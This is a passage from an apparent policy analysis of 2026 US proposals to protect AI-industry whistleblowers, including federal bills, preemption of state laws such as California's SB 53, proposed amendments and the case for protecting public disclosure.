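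In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried to attach the protections to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues describe their amendment as nearly identical to the original bill. But submitting an amendment does not guarantee a vote. The Congressional Record for June 23 lists dozens of amendments to the defence bill that the Senate set aside for possible later action.

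The full Senate does not appear to have passed its own version of the defence bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's. The full Senate also does not appear to have voted on the whistleblower amendment. The negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated December 8, and it is unclear whether it includes the amendment's terms.

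Congress has moved faster on government contractors. Existing law forbids federal contractors to punish staff for reporting certain problems, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to officials or responsible managers. Several frontier developers have had government contracts, so some engineers may already have a federal claim in version B, although a company could argue that the danger must relate to the contract. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would also protect defence contractors' staff who refuse an order to break the law on a contract, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Newsroom America reported that a Senate contractor bill was on the House's schedule for November 30.

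Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published their draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Its section 113 would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The section would not protect people who report a danger that breaks no law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this a serious defect. He also thinks the section adds little, because state laws already protect people who report lawbreaking.

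That undervalues the section in version A. It would cover contractors, whom California's lawmakers removed from SB 53. The draft would also impose new federal duties on developers, and contractors could report breaches of them. Developers would have to publish transparency reports on their frontier models, and large developers would also have to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. But those duties would expire after three years, and the section would not protect the engineer in version B. Bullock says Trahan's office has signalled that it might add protection for reports of danger.

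Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

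It is unclear whether any of these three would protect whistleblowers directly, but they could still help. Each new federal duty gives staff another kind of violation to report. A government evaluator working inside the company would be much safer to talk to than a private one, because the trade-secret immunity covers confidential reports to officials about suspected lawbreaking.

### How preemption could remove state protections

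The draft Great American AI Act would *preempt*, or override, for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. Development means what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft would not preempt laws of general application or laws about what happens after deployment.

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to decide what it covers. Bullock expects them to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. In practice, the ban regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do.

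| State law | Likely effect of the Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | None |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, general protections | None |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Survives, but with fewer state AI duties behind it |
| Developers' safety duties under SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Probably blocked |
| SB 53's protection for covered employees | Uncertain |

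The last row is uncertain because a ban on retaliation regulates employment, which is not obviously part of developing a model. But SB 53's ban applies only to frontier developers and belongs to a law about how they manage risk. Under version B, if a court blocked that ban, a safety engineer in California would lose their only clear state protection, and the draft's own whistleblower section would not replace it.

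In version A, the same engineer could still use section 1102.5, because that section also covers violations of federal law and the draft would create federal duties much like California's. Bullock would accept such an exchange if it went no further. He is more concerned about losing the stronger laws that states might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, and concludes that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

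The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no preemption clause. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer. Ganz and Koch recommend that any new whistleblower law state that its protections add to existing ones. Such a provision would have no downside and would remove an argument employers might otherwise make.

### Which additions are worth their cost

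Gitau and colleagues propose a dozen changes to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill has broad support, probably in part because its demands on companies are modest. Each change could therefore lose votes, and some are more worth that risk than others.

Covering evaluators would make it unlawful for a developer to cut off an evaluator for reporting the developer, but developers might then give fewer outsiders access. That risk is smaller where the law requires audits, as Illinois's will, because developers must then have an auditor. Independent researchers without an agreement with a developer would still depend on safe harbours, and critics facing lawsuits on anti-SLAPP laws.

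If a federal bill also protected reports of state AI law violations, a contractor in California would have a federal claim if a developer retaliated against them for reporting a breach of SB 53. Federal judges would have to interpret unfamiliar state statutes, and companies would face slightly different rules in each state. Those drawbacks seem small, because companies have to obey the state laws anyway. But the added protection would achieve little if Congress also preempted those laws.

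A ban on impeding reports would help people who never come forward. The bill as written makes a silence clause unenforceable against a protected report, but an engineer who doesn't know that may obey the clause. The proposed ban, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, would make it unlawful to keep such a clause in a contract. Companies could comply by adding a sentence or two to their agreements. The ban would need an agency with the power to enforce it, because the bill relies on claims by workers who have suffered retaliation, whereas the SEC can fine companies that break its rule.

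A 90-day presumption of retaliation, copied from California's SB 497, would add less than it appears to. Under the contributing-factor test, close timing is already good evidence, and the employer has to rebut the claim with clear and convincing evidence. The presumption would help most in New York, because of the Second Circuit's ruling against Trevor Murray. Congress should specify that the presumption doesn't lower the employer's burden later in the case.

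The case for covering equity is that shares can make up much of a worker's pay. An engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in shares, and is out of work for two years would get about $1.1 million in double back pay if only salary counted, and about $2.2 million if shares counted too. Gitau and colleagues think a court would probably count shares under the present wording, but there is little case law, and a worker has to decide whether to report before any court rules. Shares in a private company are hard to value, and their price may have changed greatly since the dismissal. An order to restore the shares themselves would avoid that problem and still fully compensate the worker.

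Visa protection would address the risk that a worker who is fired will have to leave the country, which money cannot fix. Under the proposal, a worker who made a credible showing of retaliation could stay and work in the country for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Some people might file weak complaints to gain time, so the government would have to check the evidence quickly. Visa protection is probably the hardest addition to pass, because it would bring immigration into an employment bill. The proposal borrows from the POWER Act, an immigration bill that Congress has never passed. A more modest rule could extend the usual 60-day grace period until the Labor Department makes its first finding.

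The proposed fines would be up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and up to $10,000 for an individual. The maximum would be $50 million for a developer with $5 billion in revenue, enough to get the board's attention, but $4 billion for a technology group with $400 billion, which is out of proportion to one wrongful dismissal. Companies would also challenge the plan to let the Labor Department impose the fines itself, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks to fine them for fraud. The fines would be easier to defend if a court imposed them, up to a fixed dollar limit.

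Gitau and colleagues also want prison sentences of up to a year for individuals who knowingly and willfully retaliate, and up to five years if the worker had reported a serious danger. The threat of prison might deter a manager who doesn't mind the company having to pay, but prosecutors would find intent hard to prove.

Two smaller changes would have few drawbacks. The bill could protect people who refuse an order to break the law or who help a colleague make a report. It could also make clear that a warning is protected even if giving warnings is part of the worker's job, as Ganz and Koch recommend.

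### Going public as a last resort

The AI Whistleblower Initiative published two papers in July 2026 that give opposite advice on protecting public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect workers who go public in much the same situations as the EU Directive does: when earlier reports have failed, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when official channels seem futile or unsafe. They would exclude classified information. Ganz and Koch, who also worked on that paper, do not recommend such protection in the United States because it would be unprecedented there.

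Such protection would be new for most private workers, but federal employees already have something similar. In 2003, the government warned air marshals of a possible hijacking plot and shortly afterward cancelled their overnight missions to save money. Robert MacLean, a marshal, told a reporter about the cancellations. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the law had not specifically prohibited his disclosure, so the federal whistleblower statute could protect him.

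Gitau and colleagues present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation because companies could develop models freely while staff could still alert the public if something went wrong. This argument is most persuasive in version B, where officials may have no power to act on a report. But public disclosure cannot be undone. A worker could also easily come to believe that officials would do nothing, and a court would struggle to test that belief.

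The bill offers a partial answer, because an engineer could tell any member of Congress. The Constitution protects members from being sued over what they say in a debate or hearing, so a member could make the danger public after deciding what to leave out. If Congress wants to go further, it could protect a plain description of an imminent danger, but not the release of test logs, training methods or weights. The engineer should have to tell an official first, unless there is no time.

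### Objections to wider protection

Developers have reason to worry about leaks to rivals and foreign governments. Bullock and Arnold answer that the bill protects only reports made to officials or to people inside the company. But the list of officials includes every member of Congress and, read literally, any local police department, and few of them could keep technical files safe from a foreign intelligence service. A report of an unfixed security lapse is especially sensitive because a thief could use it to find the weakness. These risks support a narrower rule under which technical files and details of security flaws could go only to a few agencies with secure systems. An engineer could still describe a danger in general terms to anyone on the list.

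Some warnings will be wrong, since test results are often ambiguous. A company might spend a few days explaining a confidential false alarm, but it could lose customers over a public one. It therefore makes sense to demand more certainty before a public disclosure, as British law does, but not before a report to a regulator. Raising the standard for every report would silence people who have good evidence of a danger but cannot yet prove it.

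Employers also fear that poor performers will report something to save their jobs. The bill would protect such workers only if they reasonably believed what they reported, and the company could still dismiss them for faults it can prove by clear and convincing evidence. That standard is demanding, so a company whose managers never wrote down the problems might have to settle. This is a good reason to keep any presumption short and rebuttable.

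On the cost of compliance, Bullock and Arnold point out that the bill doesn't require a company to file anything, pass a test or delay a product. The risk of litigation is a fairer complaint, because the bill covers every business that uses AI. Its first category includes any federal violation "committed during" AI development, which might include unpaid overtime on an AI team. A small firm could owe double back pay over a dispute that has nothing to do with the dangers of AI. Congress could require a real connection between the violation and the technology, and limit any revenue-based fines to frontier developers.

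The effect on candour inside companies is the hardest to judge. If messages about risks might reach a regulator, staff may write fewer of them. Managers may leave outspoken colleagues out of meetings, or avoid running tests that could produce an alarming record. There is little evidence of how often this happens. Fear of dismissal also keeps people quiet. Laws that require developers to test their models, like the EU's AI Act, make the tests harder to avoid.

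The objection does support stricter confidentiality for reports. The bill has no rules on how an agency must handle what it receives. Congress could require officials to keep reports confidential and exempt them from public records requests, as SB 53 does for covered employees' reports in California. Staff could then write frankly about a doubtful result with less fear that their message would appear in the press.
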